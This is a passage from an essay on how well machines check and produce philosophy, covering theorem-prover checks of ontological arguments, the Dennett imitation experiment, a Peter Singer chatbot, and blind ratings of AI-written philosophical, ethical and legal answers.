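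The provers have no information about "positive" beyond the axioms. Benzmüller and Scott illustrate this by rewriting the axioms for "negative" properties instead. The rewritten axioms imply the necessary existence of an evil being, whose properties are identical to those of Gödel's God. Only the label has changed, and the label does not affect the provers' results.

Whether the axioms are true is therefore still a matter for ordinary philosophical argument. Graham Oppy parodies the Gödelian argument with parallel premises that imply the necessary existence of a being less than God. He contends that an atheist has equally good grounds for accepting these premises. Pruss, in *A Gödelian Ontological Argument Defended*, replies that the parody fails, though how it fails depends on whether a further axiom about positive properties is true. A checker could confirm Pruss's claim that this axiom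 is incompatible with Oppy's premises, but not that anyone should believe the axiom. Benzmüller and Scott acknowledge that it is still controversial whether Gödel's postulates are convincing.

### Anselm's argument and a misleading shortcut

Anselm of Canterbury's argument, from the eleventh century, is older and less technical. He describes God as that than which nothing greater can be conceived, and argues that such a being must exist in reality as well as in the mind. In 1991 Oppenheimer and Zalta, in *On the Logic of the Ontological Argument*, gave a formal reading of it with three premises:

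- Of any two distinct things, one is greater than the other.
- There is a conceivable thing than which nothing greater is conceivable.
- If that thing does not exist in reality, something greater than it is conceivable.

"There is" in the second premise does not imply existence in reality, since that would assume what Anselm wants to prove. The first premise ensures that the description fits only one thing. This premise is hard to believe as it stands, because it rules out ties, and two people might well be equally great.

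Oppenheimer and Zalta later gave the argument to a theorem prover called Prover9. According to *A Computationally-Discovered Simplification of the Ontological Argument* (2011), Prover9 found a valid argument that used only the last of the three premises.

The following year Paweł Garbacz published a reply, *Prover9's Simplification Explained Away*. In *A Computational Implementation of the Ontological Argument (Corrected)*, Oppenheimer and Zalta (2017) credit him with noticing some of the faults in their translation. Prover9 has no notation for phrases such as "the thing than which nothing greater is conceivable", so they had to paraphrase. Their paraphrase used the same formula for two different claims, which made the proof too easy. With a more faithful translation, Prover9 needed all three premises. Oppenheimer and Zalta still defend a one-premise argument that the episode led them to,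 but it is not the proof that Prover9 found.

This argument is valid, but its premise gives an atheist little reason to change their mind. In the logic that Oppenheimer and Zalta use, a simple statement about "the such-and-such" is false unless exactly one thing fits the description. So if something is greater than the thing than which nothing greater is conceivable, there must be such a thing. But by its own description, nothing conceivable is greater than it. The second half of the premise can therefore never be true, and to claim that something impossible follows if God does not exist amounts to claiming that God exists. In *Anselm's God in Isabelle/HOL*, Blumson (2026) verified that the premise and the conclusion are equivalent.

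An argument of this kind can still be useful if its premise has separate support. A file from the research institute SRI, written for another checker called PVS, derives the premise from other assumptions, including that anything that really exists is greater than anything that does not. Oppenheimer and Zalta also revised the premise. *Three Approaches to AI–Religion Research* explains that their 2021 version applies to anything than which nothing greater is conceivable, without assuming that there is such a thing. With this version, the argument needs the other two premises again. An atheist can accept the revised premise and deny that anything fits Anselm's description, so the two sides can still debate whether anything does.

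### Does translation decide the question?

These cases support a general objection to checking philosophy by machine. Someone has to interpret an argument before a machine can check it, and philosophers often disagree about the interpretation. Many recent writers take Anselm's argument to be about possibility and necessity, but Oppenheimer and Zalta follow Jonathan Barnes in denying this, so anyone who checks their version has already taken a side in that dispute.

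Gödel's argument raises a subtler version of the problem, because he did not say whether "positive" applies to concepts or only to the sets of things they pick out. If the tallest person in a room is also the oldest, "being the tallest" and "being the oldest" pick out the same person, but they are different concepts and could pick out different people in other circumstances. Benzmüller and Scott choose concepts and get the collapse, while the logician Melvin Fitting chose sets and avoided it. Both versions pass a proof checker, so checking them does not show which one Gödel meant.

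Gödel's manuscript assumes that the conjunction of two positive properties is positive, rather than assuming outright that being Godlike is positive. A footnote extends the assumption to any number of properties. Without the footnote, the provers could not show that a Godlike being is possible, and Odifreddi and Gomes reported this as a failure of the programs. Benzmüller has since used a counterexample with infinitely many individuals to show that the conclusion does not follow without the footnote. The program that had searched for counterexamples could only find finite ones.

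Defenders of formalisation reply that a translator at least has to make such choices openly, where others can challenge them. For example, when Blumson entered the one-premise version of Anselm's argument, Isabelle produced a counterexample, and the argument became valid only after he added an assumption about the logical behaviour of "greater than". He also found that no version needed the corresponding assumption about "exists". Whether existence is a genuine predicate is one of the most controversial questions about Anselm's argument, but philosophers who attack the argument on that point may be attacking an assumption it does not use.

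The reply is a good one, but a checker can expose a hidden assumption only if the translation allows that assumption to be false. Oppenheimer and Zalta's Prover9 translation built in the assumption about "greater than", so the program never flagged it. Garbacz found faults in that translation by reading it.

### Language models as translators

Language models could greatly reduce the work of formalisation. Benzmüller used Anthropic's Claude to help formalise his 2026 paper, then reviewed everything himself. Of its 170 formal statements, Isabelle's kernel checked 125 as theorems. Most of the others rest on finite examples found by a separate program, and the paper lists which results depend on which kind of check.

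That is one expert working with a model on an argument he has studied for over a decade, so it is weak evidence of how often models get such translations wrong. The most comparable error rates come from *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026), which tested models on a logic textbook. Models did best at translating the chapters on basic logic and scored nearly zero on two of the more advanced ones. When they had to prove the theorems, every model's pass rate was in single digits. Models working in several steps, as agents, produced more code that compiled but no more correct results, apparently because compiler errors reveal bad syntax but not mistaken meaning.

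These figures date from June 2026, and current models would probably do much better at the proving, given the Lean proofs that OpenAI released in October. For philosophy, mistakes in translating an argument's meaning are a more lasting problem. A grader can check the translation of a textbook theorem, such as Fermat's last theorem, against an agreed meaning. Oppenheimer and Zalta were experts, yet they made a mistake in translating their own formal argument. Graders may not even agree on what counts as an error in translating a paragraph of Anselm.

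Pensatura, the prototype that Clay is building with Caleb Ontiveros, keeps a record that could make such disagreements easier to trace. Its AI tasks look into sources, develop arguments and examine objections, and the system stores the results for later inquiries to use or challenge. Each argument has a list of premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, so people or later AI tasks can object to that claim without disputing any premise. The system also keeps rival interpretations of a text and distinguishes an improved argument from the one the author actually gave. Oppenheimer and Zalta's one-premise argument would need to be labeled as an improved version.

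Lean checks only the arguments that Pensatura has formalised. One of Clay's examples is an AI company deciding how much authority to give a research system that helped design its own evaluations. An argument might run: no company should trust an evaluation that the system under test could have influenced; this system could have influenced its evaluation; so the company should not trust it. The conclusion plainly follows, and Lean could confirm this, but the dispute would be over the first premise. That premise looks too strict, since a company might reasonably give such an evaluation some weight. Pensatura's separate machinery for assessing probabilities seems better suited to a question of degree, though its results will depend on the probabilities it is given.

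Scale could also be a problem. Clay puts the project's usage at around two billion tokens (short pieces of text) a day and expects it to grow. People could compare only a small fraction of that with the original arguments, so other models would have to check most of the translations.

Justin Weinberg, who introduced Clay's post on Daily Nous, doubts the project's premise that philosophy mainly aims to produce answers. The Sooty Empiric's *Arguments in Philosophy* (2023) raises a related doubt about arguments. It suggests that many professional philosophers probably could not quickly recall Plato's argument for the existence of the forms or Bentham's for utilitarianism. Plato and Bentham contributed mainly by stating these positions clearly, and some of the original arguments would not impress anyone today. A proof checker could help to assess better arguments that came later, such as the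 economist John Harsanyi's for utilitarianism, but utilitarianism had been winning followers for well over a century by then.

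## The Dennett experiment: telling a model's answers from a philosopher's own

A proof checker can't assess whether a philosophical essay is worth reading, so most of the evidence about AI-written philosophy comes from human readers. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser, 2023) reports the best-known experiment, which tested whether people could distinguish Daniel Dennett's answers to philosophical questions from those of a language model trained on his work. This is a narrower task than judging the quality of the answers. Dennett took part in the experiment by answering the questions himself.

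The model was a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out in 2020 and is far weaker than current systems, so the results are a poor guide to what AI can do now. The experiment's design is still worth studying in detail, partly because people often misreport the results.

### How the researchers built the test

GPT-3 writes by repeatedly predicting which token is likely to come next and adding it to the text. OpenAI had trained it on a huge general collection of writing. The researchers then fine-tuned it, meaning they continued its training on a smaller, specialised collection, in this case 15 books and 269 articles by Dennett. They called the result DigiDan. They had already tried this with Kant, but Dennett was alive and could answer questions himself. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, he gave his permission, and the team agreed not to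 publish any of the model's text without his consent.

*Results* (2022), a post on Eric Schwitzgebel's blog The Splintered Mind, describes the procedure. Dennett wrote short answers to ten questions on subjects such as consciousness, God and free will. The researchers put the same questions to DigiDan as an interview, with Dennett's name where the reply should begin. They cut each reply at a full stop to make it about as long as Dennett's. If his answer had 40 words, for example, they cut DigiDan's at the first full stop after it had reached 35. They threw out about a third of the replies, either because they ended too early or because they contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett", which presumably meant the model had begun writing the next part of the interview.

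For each question, the researchers used the first four replies that passed, regardless of quality, and edited them further only to make the quotation marks and dashes uniform. Schwitzgebel later noticed that he had cut three of the 40 replies at the wrong length, but leaving out the three affected questions would have made no material difference.

The 425 participants came from three groups. The first was 25 experts on Dennett's work, whom Dennett or Strasser had nominated. Another 302 people followed a link from Schwitzgebel's blog. Of these, 57 percent reported a graduate degree in philosophy, and 64 percent had read more than 100 pages of Dennett. The remaining 98 were college graduates from Prolific, a website researchers use to recruit study participants.

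Experts and blog readers saw all ten questions, each with five answers in random order. They guessed which answer was Dennett's, then rated all five on a five-point scale for how closely each resembled what he might say. The Prolific participants saw only five questions. Since most of them would not know Dennett, their task was to recognise a human philosopher's answer rather than Dennett's in particular. The researchers told them that a well-known philosopher had written one answer and that a program trained on that philosopher's works had produced the rest. They could earn an extra dollar by getting at least three right.

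### What the groups scored

Schwitzgebel and Strasser predicted that the experts would choose correctly at least 80 percent of the time. The experts were right 51 percent of the time, where guessing would give 20 percent. None got all ten questions right, and only one got nine. The blog readers did almost as well, at 48 percent. The Prolific participants averaged 1.2 out of five, or 24 percent, which is close to chance.

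Surprisingly, the experts barely beat the blog readers. General training in philosophy may have helped about as much as close knowledge of Dennett, at least with answers this short. But blog readers who expected to do well may also have been more likely to take the quiz.

In the preliminary results on Schwitzgebel's blog, the experts rated Dennett's answers 3.5 on average and the machine's 2.3, on a scale where 2 meant "a little like what Dennett might say", 3 meant "somewhat like" and 4 meant "a lot like". The experts saw a clear difference overall, though they did not find even Dennett's own answers especially typical of him. The machine's average combines good imitations with obvious failures, so an expert who dismissed three of the four machine answers at once could still mistake the fourth for Dennett's.

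### Why 51 percent is not a coin toss

Many accounts of the study overstate the machine's success. Vice's headline said that AI had successfully impersonated a famous philosopher, although the article gave the scores correctly. Chiodo (2026), in *What AI philosophers lack*, calls the study a kind of Turing test and supposes that, in most cases, even the experts cannot tell the answers apart. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, reports that experts did better than chance but then states that the models can "convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning", which the study did not test.

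The 25 experts got 127 of their 250 choices right, or 51 percent. Each question had five possible answers, so by guessing they would have got about 50 right, and only very rarely more than 70. The 51 percent figure may cause some of the confusion, because it is about what guessing would produce if there were only two answers. As a group, the experts could certainly tell the difference some of the time, but it is not clear that every individual could. Someone who guesses on all ten questions will get three or more right about a third of the time, so an expert who scored three may have been guessing.

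We can roughly estimate how often the experts recognised Dennett's answer if we assume that they otherwise guessed at random among the five. If they recognised it in a share k of cases, their expected score would be k + 0.2(1 − k). Their score of 0.51 then gives a k of about 0.39.

| Group | Questions each | Correct | Implied k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, as predicted | 10 | 80% | 0.75 |
| Experts | 10 | 51% | 0.39 |
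| Blog readers | 10 | 48% | 0.35 |
| Prolific participants | 5 | 24% | 0.05 |

Under this model, the researchers had expected the experts to recognise Dennett's answer in three-quarters of cases, but they did so in about two-fifths. If they had been choosing between Dennett's answer and one machine answer instead of four, they would have scored about 69 percent.

The model assumes that a judge either knows the answer or guesses evenly among all five options, and that nothing misleads them. Real experts do not behave this way. On a question about whether robots could have beliefs, five of the 25 experts chose Dennett's answer, as guessing would predict. But the other 20 votes split 11, 8, 1 and 0 among the machine's four answers, while guessers would have spread them fairly evenly. The experts had reasons for their choices, and on this question those reasons led most of them to wrong answers.

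The experts may also have been better at ruling out bad imitations than at recognising Dennett. If they could always rule out two of the machine's answers, and guessed among the other three when they didn't recognise Dennett's, they would need to recognise his only about a quarter of the time to score 51 percent. If they could always rule out three, guessing between the last two would give about the same score. So 0.39 is a convenient summary of the score, not a measurement of what the experts knew. Newer models make fewer obvious blunders, so experts who relied on spotting them would do much worse.

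### Two questions that a machine answer won

On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of the machine answers than chose Dennett's. One was the question about robots, which also asked whether people have beliefs in some more substantial sense than chess computers do. Dennett replied that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they are not autonomous agents and cannot act on beliefs. He added that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still to "have a baby". The winning machine answer said that some robots already have beliefs and desires, and mentioned the work of Rodney Brooks's group at MIT.

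Schwitzgebel (2025) argues in *DigiDan's "Mistake"* that the experts had good reason to choose as they did. Dennett was perhaps best known for the view that to have beliefs is simply to behave in ways that people can predict effectively by ascribing beliefs and desires and assuming rational action. On this view, a chess computer has beliefs, because the easiest way to predict its next move is to suppose that it wants to win and believes its queen is under threat. Dennett became much more sceptical about AI late in his career, but he had written far less in that vein, so the machine's answer was arguably truer to his collected works than his own. Dennett told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence, because he still regarded chess computers as very limited agents of a sort.

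The other question was whether human beings have free will and what kinds of freedom are worth having. Dennett answered that anyone who asks already shows they have free will, since they can ask for reasons and consider whether those reasons are persuasive. Eight experts chose this answer. Eleven chose a machine answer that called the question "huge and complex", proposed to start by acknowledging different types of freedom, and gave one example, freedom from physical constraint. Compatibilists, who think people can have free will even if earlier causes determine everything they do, often begin by distinguishing types of freedom, and Dennett was a prominent compatibilist.

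The opening is plausible, but the researchers cut the text there to match the length of Dennett's 40-word answer. Dennett's answer included a short argument, while DigiDan's was cut off after saying that one would follow. One expert chose a third answer, which said that *Freedom Evolves* would appear the following year, although Dennett had already published it in 2003.

One reader who commented on the blog thought Dennett's joke about having a baby looked like something "tacked on by a computer glitch", while another called it "delightfully clever" and said it gave away which answer was Dennett's. So judges may notice the same feature of a text and draw opposite conclusions about who wrote it.

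### Whether the model was copying

If DigiDan had copied passages from Dennett's books, the experts who chose its answers would have been choosing Dennett's own words. *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words* (Schwitzgebel 2022) reports two checks for copying. The plagiarism checker Turnitin found an overall similarity of 5 percent between the machine's answers and existing texts, which is low for any piece of writing, and flagged no passage as similar to the training material. The researchers also searched for exact matches with that material and found five strings of seven or more words and 16 of six words. The longest, at 11 words, contained the title of one of Dennett's books, and most of the others were stock phrases such as "there is no such thing as".

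A commenter asked whether the researchers had run the same checks on Dennett's own answers. That comparison would have been useful, because authors repeat themselves too, but DigiDan's answers contain so little copying that it would hardly change the conclusion. The checks do not show that DigiDan's answers contained new ideas. Its answer about robots restated one of Dennett's published views in new words.

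Dennett told Vice that most of the machine's answers were "pretty good" but that a few were nonsense or got his views plainly wrong. He said the best ones "say something I would sign on to without further ado". This is one person's informal reaction, but it tests the content more directly than the experts' guesses do, because he was judging whether he agreed with the answers, while the experts were guessing which ones he had written. He was also alarmed. He called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist" and wanted legislation against some uses of such systems.

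### What a short answer can show

The study gives good evidence that a fine-tuned model from several years ago could often produce a short passage that experts took for Dennett's. Schwitzgebel insisted that it was not a Turing test, because the judges saw single replies and could not ask follow-up questions. He had no doubt that experts who talked to GPT-3 at length would soon have realised that it was not Dennett. He also wrote that the results do not imply that DigiDan thinks like a philosopher.

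Participants judged likeness to Dennett, even in their ratings, and did not have to say whether an answer was correct, well argued or interesting. Other researchers have since collected blind ratings of quality. The two published abstracts blur the difference between likeness and quality a little. In one, the question is whether language models can produce texts that are difficult to distinguish from a human philosopher's, which is what the experiment tested. The version for the journal *Mind & Language*, by Schwitzgebel and colleagues, opens with the question of whether they can produce "expert-quality" texts. Inferring quality from likeness requires assuming that an answer that passes for Dennett's is about as good as his. The truncated answer on free will is a clear counterexample, because it announces a distinction without making an argument.

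The test also penalizes originality, because judges have to choose the answer that best fits what they already know of a philosopher. Dennett lost votes on the robot question because he had changed his mind. A philosopher who had just come up with a new position would presumably have done even worse.

The test didn't cover sustained argument. A 40-word answer has no difficult step to rush through, unlike the flawed proofs in First Proof. It also doesn't have to anticipate objections or stay consistent with claims made ten pages earlier, and much of what referees look for in a philosophy paper is of this kind.

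A commenter suggested that the judges might have done barely better than chance if an expert had first picked out the best quarter of the machine's replies. Schwitzgebel agreed that scores would have dropped but doubted that they would have dropped that far. Adding more machine answers to each question would also lower the chance score and give the model more opportunities to produce something convincing.

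Chiodo doubts that DigiDan's answers could contain philosophical insight, however well they read. She compares the model to a caged parrot. Seeing the parrot might lead someone to a worthwhile thought about freedom, but only by accident, because the parrot knows nothing about what freedom means to people. The comparison seems too strong, because DigiDan's training on Dennett's books made compatibilist answers more likely, whereas a parrot has no particular connection with compatibilism. But she is right that people can mistake a text for Dennett's even if it contains no insight.

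### The Peter Singer chatbot

Later imitations can hold a conversation, so users can see how they respond to objections. The best-documented is Peter Singer AI, modelled on the utilitarian philosopher known for his work on animals and global poverty. Its developer, Sankalpa Ghose, explains in *Is that what I think like?* that he collected Singer's writings, chose priority topics and refined the chatbot's persona by testing it with Singer and colleagues. Singer found an early version accurate about his views but less direct than his own writing. He also objected to the word "delves", which he says he never uses. From September 2024, users in 100 countries exchanged more than 80,000 messages with the chatbot.

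*Sentience and Beyond* (Ghose, Häyry and Singer, 2025) is an interview with the Singer chatbot, published in an ethics journal. Matti Häyry, a philosopher who knows Singer well, asked whether researchers should stop experimenting on tiny roundworms if the worms might be sentient. Häyry recounts in *Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?* that the chatbot first gave a standard utilitarian answer, that the work should continue because the harm to the worms is negligible and the benefits could be huge. When Häyry gently pressed it on the need for caution when we cannot be sure, it gradually came to agree with him. Singer himself did not, pointing out that flatulence in public is legal, so it would be odd to ban researchers from exposing worms to bad smells.

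The chatbot's first answer would probably have done well in a test like Dennett's. It differed noticeably from a philosopher only when someone argued with it and it readily gave way. Ghose had deliberately made the persona friendly, so this may have come from that choice rather than from a limit on what the model could do. But knowing when to hold a position against an objection is a large part of a philosopher's work.

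Häyry found the experience "almost authentic" apart from this reluctance to confront him, and Singer agreed. Interviewers for Enfoque Educación's *From Digital Doppelgänger to the Real Philosopher* put the same questions to Singer and the chatbot and found the answers "strikingly aligned", though Singer thought the chatbot might be a little more cautious than he was. Everyone making these judgments knew which answers came from the chatbot, and Singer had helped to make it. Their judgments are therefore weaker evidence of resemblance than the Dennett results, even though the chatbot is much more capable than the Dennett model.

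Häyry also asks whether the chatbot might have been right about Singer, in that his published work points towards more caution than he now accepts. The robot question raised the same difficulty about Dennett. Schwitzgebel describes a digital replica as a snapshot, or an average, of what a person has produced over time. His student Bhavya Sharma, who built a replica of him called e-Schwitz, argues that designers have to trade fidelity against novelty, because a perfectly faithful replica could only quote and one that speculates too freely loses what was distinctive about the philosopher. An imitation test rewards fidelity, so a replica that does well on it may be a poor guide to what the philosopher would say about something new.

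### Longer work and newer models

Deng and Liu (2026), in *The Relic Condition*, tested imitations of two established scholars on longer academic tasks, though in heritage studies rather than philosophy. They analysed each scholar's publications, about 1,742 pages in one case, and turned their findings into detailed written instructions for a language model. The two bots reviewed papers, supervised doctoral work, wrote lectures and debated each other. Three senior academics judged all the reviewing and supervision up to standard and recommended appointing both bots at Senior Lecturer level or above.

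The bots also differed from each other in ways that matched the scholars they imitated. One was better at drawing conceptual boundaries and the other at turning criticism into research plans, and each kept its main commitments when the researchers changed who spoke first. The Dennett study could not test this kind of consistency. But the sample was small, with three reviewers and two scholars from a single subfield, and Deng and Liu offer their result only as proof that such a thing is possible. The reviewers were also judging the quality of the work, not trying to distinguish it from the scholars' own.

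Schwitzgebel's remark that conversation would soon expose the machine now seems less reliable as a general rule. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes live tests in which judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time when it was instructed to adopt a persona. But passing for a human is much easier than passing for a particular philosopher among people who have spent years reading him, so these tests do not show how well a current model would fool Dennett experts. It would probably do considerably better than GPT-3, but no study published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the experiment with experts judging a newer imitation of a philosopher under blind conditions.

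Dennett died in 2024, so repeating the experiment with him would mean reusing his ten answers. These have been online since 2022, and a newer model may have been trained on them. A fair repetition would need another philosopher to write new answers, preferably long enough to contain an argument.

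## Blind ratings of AI-written philosophy and ethics

In a blind rating, judges score how good each text is, rather than trying to recognise one man's writing as Dennett's experts did. Meng, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected such ratings once a year for three years in *Can Intelligent User Interfaces Engage in Philosophical Discussions?*, the small study behind Weinberg's remarks about changing standards. By 2025, a group of philosophy scholars and students rated a model's answers above those of philosophy professors, even though they maintained in interviews that AI could not really do philosophy.

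### The yearly scores

The researchers found their 16 raters through social media. When the study began, nine of the raters were students, including three undergraduates, and only four were professors. Some later dropped out, leaving at most 14 by 2025. A second group, of 11 professors with doctorates, wrote the human answers.

Each year the raters proposed the questions they thought would best separate a human answer from a machine's. These included giving a rigorous argument, with premises and a conclusion, that people have free will, and defending the view that beauty is objective against someone who points out how much tastes differ between cultures. Each professor answered one question, picked at random, while an OpenAI model answered all of them. The researchers then removed the names, mixed the answers and gave them to the raters.

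The raters had also written the marking scheme, which has six scales from 1 to 5, each with a description of what the marks mean. For originality, 1 means restating existing views, 3 means combining different viewpoints into a new understanding, and 5 means the answer could advance the current scholarly debate.

| Year | Model | Model's average | Professors' average | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
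| 2023 | GPT-3.5 | 2.85 | 3.45 | −0.60 |
| 2024 | GPT-4 | 3.75 | 3.82 | −0.07 |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 4.35 | 3.91 | 0.44 |

The professors' average rose by almost half a point, although the same 11 people wrote the answers every year. The professors may have taken more care over time, or the raters may have become more generous. Comparing the two columns within a year is therefore safer than comparing the model's scores across years.

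In 2025 the model was ahead on every scale:

| Scale | GPT-4.5 | Professors | Model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.5 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| Clarity | 4.6 | 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Coherence | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.7 |
| Argumentative rigour | 4.4 | 3.9 | 0.5 |
| Philosophical depth | 4.1 | 3.7 | 0.4 |
| Originality | 3.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |

The overall scores are simple averages of the six scales, so coherence counts for as much as originality. The model still leads by about 4.2 to 3.8 without clarity and coherence, the two scales that depend most on how an answer reads, which suggests that it didn't win on presentation alone.

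Chance is a more serious worry. There were only 11 human answers a year, and Meng and colleagues report no significance tests and no measure of how much the scores varied. If three of the 11 professors had rushed their answers and scored two points below their usual standard, that alone would have lowered the professors' average by 0.55, more than the model's whole lead. Some may well have rushed, since the study paid each participant 40 yuan a year, less than six US dollars. The model also answered every question while each professor answered only one, so their averages are based on partly different sets of questions.

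The professors may also have used language models. In *Skill Issue*, Skorburg (2026) points to some evidence that philosophers have used them in published papers without saying so, and Meng and colleagues don't describe any check on whether their professors did the same. If some did, part of the study compared AI output with writing that was itself produced with AI.

Many of the raters were junior to the people they were rating. This probably matters most for originality, because someone who has read little of the literature can easily mistake a familiar synthesis for a new one. Penner had the same worry about referees, who are mostly much better read than a second-year undergraduate. The paper also shows signs of haste. It describes the data analysis as ongoing and includes a chart of completion times for a "Human+AI" condition that appears nowhere in its methods.

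The study is therefore decent evidence that some trained readers like a 2025 model's short philosophical answers at least as much as professors' answers, but weak evidence about the size of the difference. Current models are much stronger than GPT-4.5, so a repeat with one of them would probably favour the AI more.

### What the raters said in interviews

In 2023 most participants were hostile to AI or had hardly used it. One professor said he had dismissed ChatGPT as "a sophisticated parrot", and another participant said people in his circle commonly regarded using it for philosophy as cheating. By 2024 most saw AI as a useful assistant. One used it to sort through different philosophers' definitions of the sublime but did the comparison and analysis alone. In 2025, when they knew the technology best, their view of its role in philosophy became more negative again. They granted that it was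 good at formal logic, better than some students, but questioned whether it understood anything.

Some of these doubts were about what a machine is, and others were about how the model argued. One professor asked whether a model could feel cut off from things as they are in themselves, as a person might when life goes badly, and concluded that a thing without such experience has no real philosophical problems. A student who attacked the model's argument for free will found that it either repeated its original points or brought in an irrelevant theory. The Singer chatbot had nearly the opposite fault, because it conceded too readily. In both cases, the user discovered the fault only by arguing with the machine.

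American philosophers had made similar complaints a year or two earlier. In *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools*, Ye, Moore and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 professional philosophers from 14 departments, and those with little experience of language models tried GPT-4 during the interview. None thought current models could reliably help with the parts of their work that require critical thinking. They called the models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly" because the models would not commit to a view and showed no curiosity. The interviews were not blind, and they concerned whether a model is a good thinking partner, which a rating of a single answer does not measure.

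### Two readings of the gap

A later version of the Meng study, which Weinberg quotes, calls the difference between the interviews and the scores "a failure of expectation calibration", meaning that the participants' beliefs about AI did not keep up with their own ratings of it. Weinberg's blunter interpretation is that they were defensively moving the goalposts. The study suggests a kinder one, that the exercise drew their attention to parts of philosophy they regard as irreducibly human, such as lived experience and the willingness to question one's own framework. Weinberg suspects there is some truth in both.

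It can be argued that the participants changed their standards after a model did well. They chose the six scales themselves, and the model did well on all six. They explained its shortcomings by appealing to suffering, intuition and "a commitment to life", none of which is on the scales. In 2024 one of them dismissed the model's apparent syntheses as concepts spliced together without a coherent path between them. A year later the group as a whole scored the model's originality slightly above the professors'.

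But the order of events is evidence against this reading. Each year's interviews came before that year's ratings, so when participants gave their most developed criticisms in 2025, they had not yet rated GPT-4.5's answers. In the most recent blind test, the professors had still been slightly ahead. Participants therefore cannot have been reacting to the professors' defeat that year, though they had presumably noticed the models improving when they used them themselves. They had also made some of the same objections in 2023, when AI's answers were plainly worse than the professors'. For example, they already complained then that AI bypassed slow reading and hard thinking.

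The interviews and the scores may not conflict. A rater can consistently think that a model writes better short answers than most professors but cannot match them in an argument, or that it lacks something a philosopher needs that doesn't show in writing. The scores do conflict with the narrower claim that the model's *answers* lack originality. Even here, comparing each rater's scores with the same rater's interview would help, because a group average could combine high scores from a few enthusiasts with low scores from several sceptics whose interviews match their scores.

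Meng and colleagues suggest that the marking scheme failed to capture what the participants valued, including a willingness to question premises. One student said that this was the mark of real profundity and that AI never does it. Yet under the scheme, an answer can earn full marks for depth if it "powerfully challenges the foundations of the question itself". It can also earn them by engaging deeply with the philosophical tradition, which may be much easier for a model trained on a vast amount of philosophy. Scoring the two separately would show which one the raters were rewarding.

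### Moral advice and moral reasoning

In ethics, the judges have often been members of the public. Dillion and colleagues (2025) asked ordinary Americans to rate advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah responds to readers' moral problems. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice slightly higher. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) sums up the finding as a model rivalling an expert ethicist in "perceived moral expertise".

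The ratings record how lay readers perceived the advice. Their opinion carries some weight, since advice columns are written for them. But they may not notice when the advice ignores a relevant obligation or applies a principle its author would reject in a similar case, which ethicists are supposed to be good at noticing. The result shows that GPT-4o could write moral advice that readers respect, but not whether Appiah's colleagues would have preferred it to his.

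Researchers have reached different conclusions about models' moral reasoning, partly because they measure it differently. Researchers using MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, scored models against criteria that people had written for each ethical scenario, and found their reasoning limited. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* concludes that models identify morally relevant facts and weigh them at least as well as experts do. It adds that even some smaller models do well when researchers elicit their reasoning better.

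Graders who follow a list of criteria can underrate an original answer, because they give no credit for a good point that the list's writers did not think of. Graders who go by their general impression can credit such a point, but they can also reward an answer for sounding wise.

### Sixteen law professors

Law is a useful comparison because many legal questions also call for judgment, but lawyers share more settled materials than philosophers do. *Law Professors prefer AI* (2026) describes a Stanford University experiment on short answers like those a tutor might give students in a contracts course. Sixteen American law professors wrote 40 representative questions and their own answers. They then made 2,918 blind comparisons between human answers and answers from language models.

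The models won 75 percent of the time on average, and did about as well as the best professors. The judges flagged about 12 percent of the professors' answers and 3.5 percent of the models' as harmful, presumably because they might mislead a student. The preference for AI was consistent across judges.

This is stronger evidence than the Meng study in several ways. The judges were all established members of the profession, and each made about 180 comparisons. They chose directly between two answers, so they didn't have to decide what score an answer deserved for depth. The harm flags are especially informative because flagging an answer as harmful normally means finding something wrong with it, whereas a judge might prefer an answer for its smooth prose without being able to say why.

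The result probably applies best to the parts of philosophy that resemble a law tutorial. One of the Meng questions asked how Kant's categorical imperative differs from the utilitarian principle of the greatest happiness. Philosophers broadly agree on what a good short answer would include, just as law professors agree on the elements of a contract. The Stanford professors' preferences reflected shared professional standards, but it is less clear that philosophers share standards for judging an original argument about free will. Teaching also takes a particular skill, so a professor's terse, correct answer may lose to a model's answer that explains each term, even though a referee would not hold the same terseness against a colleague's paper.

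### Length, fluency and style

The researchers in the Dennett experiment cut the machine's answers to about the length of Dennett's. Meng and colleagues don't report controlling for length, although their marking scheme probably favours longer answers. For rigour, clear and complete reasoning that ignores counterarguments earns about a 3, and a 5 requires handling complex objections. Someone who writes 150 words for a token payment has little room for objections, whereas a model can produce 800 words in seconds. If that happened, part of the model's lead in rigour came from the length of its answers.

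Researchers can control for length by setting the same word limit for everyone. They can also use the human answers alone to estimate how much an extra hundred words tends to add to a score, then adjust the model's scores accordingly. This adjustment can overcorrect, because the extra words may include a reply to an objection that a good essay needs. A word limit needs no such adjustment, but it tests only whether the model writes good short answers.

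Fluency is harder to control for. A reader who enjoys the prose may give higher marks for depth and rigour without realising why. *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026) offers some evidence on whether practised judges make this mistake. It had 120 members of university debate teams rate debates by people and by language models on seven-point scales, with the sources hidden and the order random. Debates by GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the two models whose debates seemed most human, scored higher than the human debates for making their values clear, at 6.01 and 5.93 against 5.77. But the human debates scored highest for keeping to a focused set of values. When asked which of two debates on the same topic was better focused, judges chose the human one 74 percent of the time.

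So these judges could admire an AI debate's clarity without assuming that the rest of it was good. The differences in clarity were small relative to the variation in scores, but the preference for the humans' focus was substantial. Philosophers might likewise find each sentence of an AI essay clear and still object that the essay makes six points instead of developing one.

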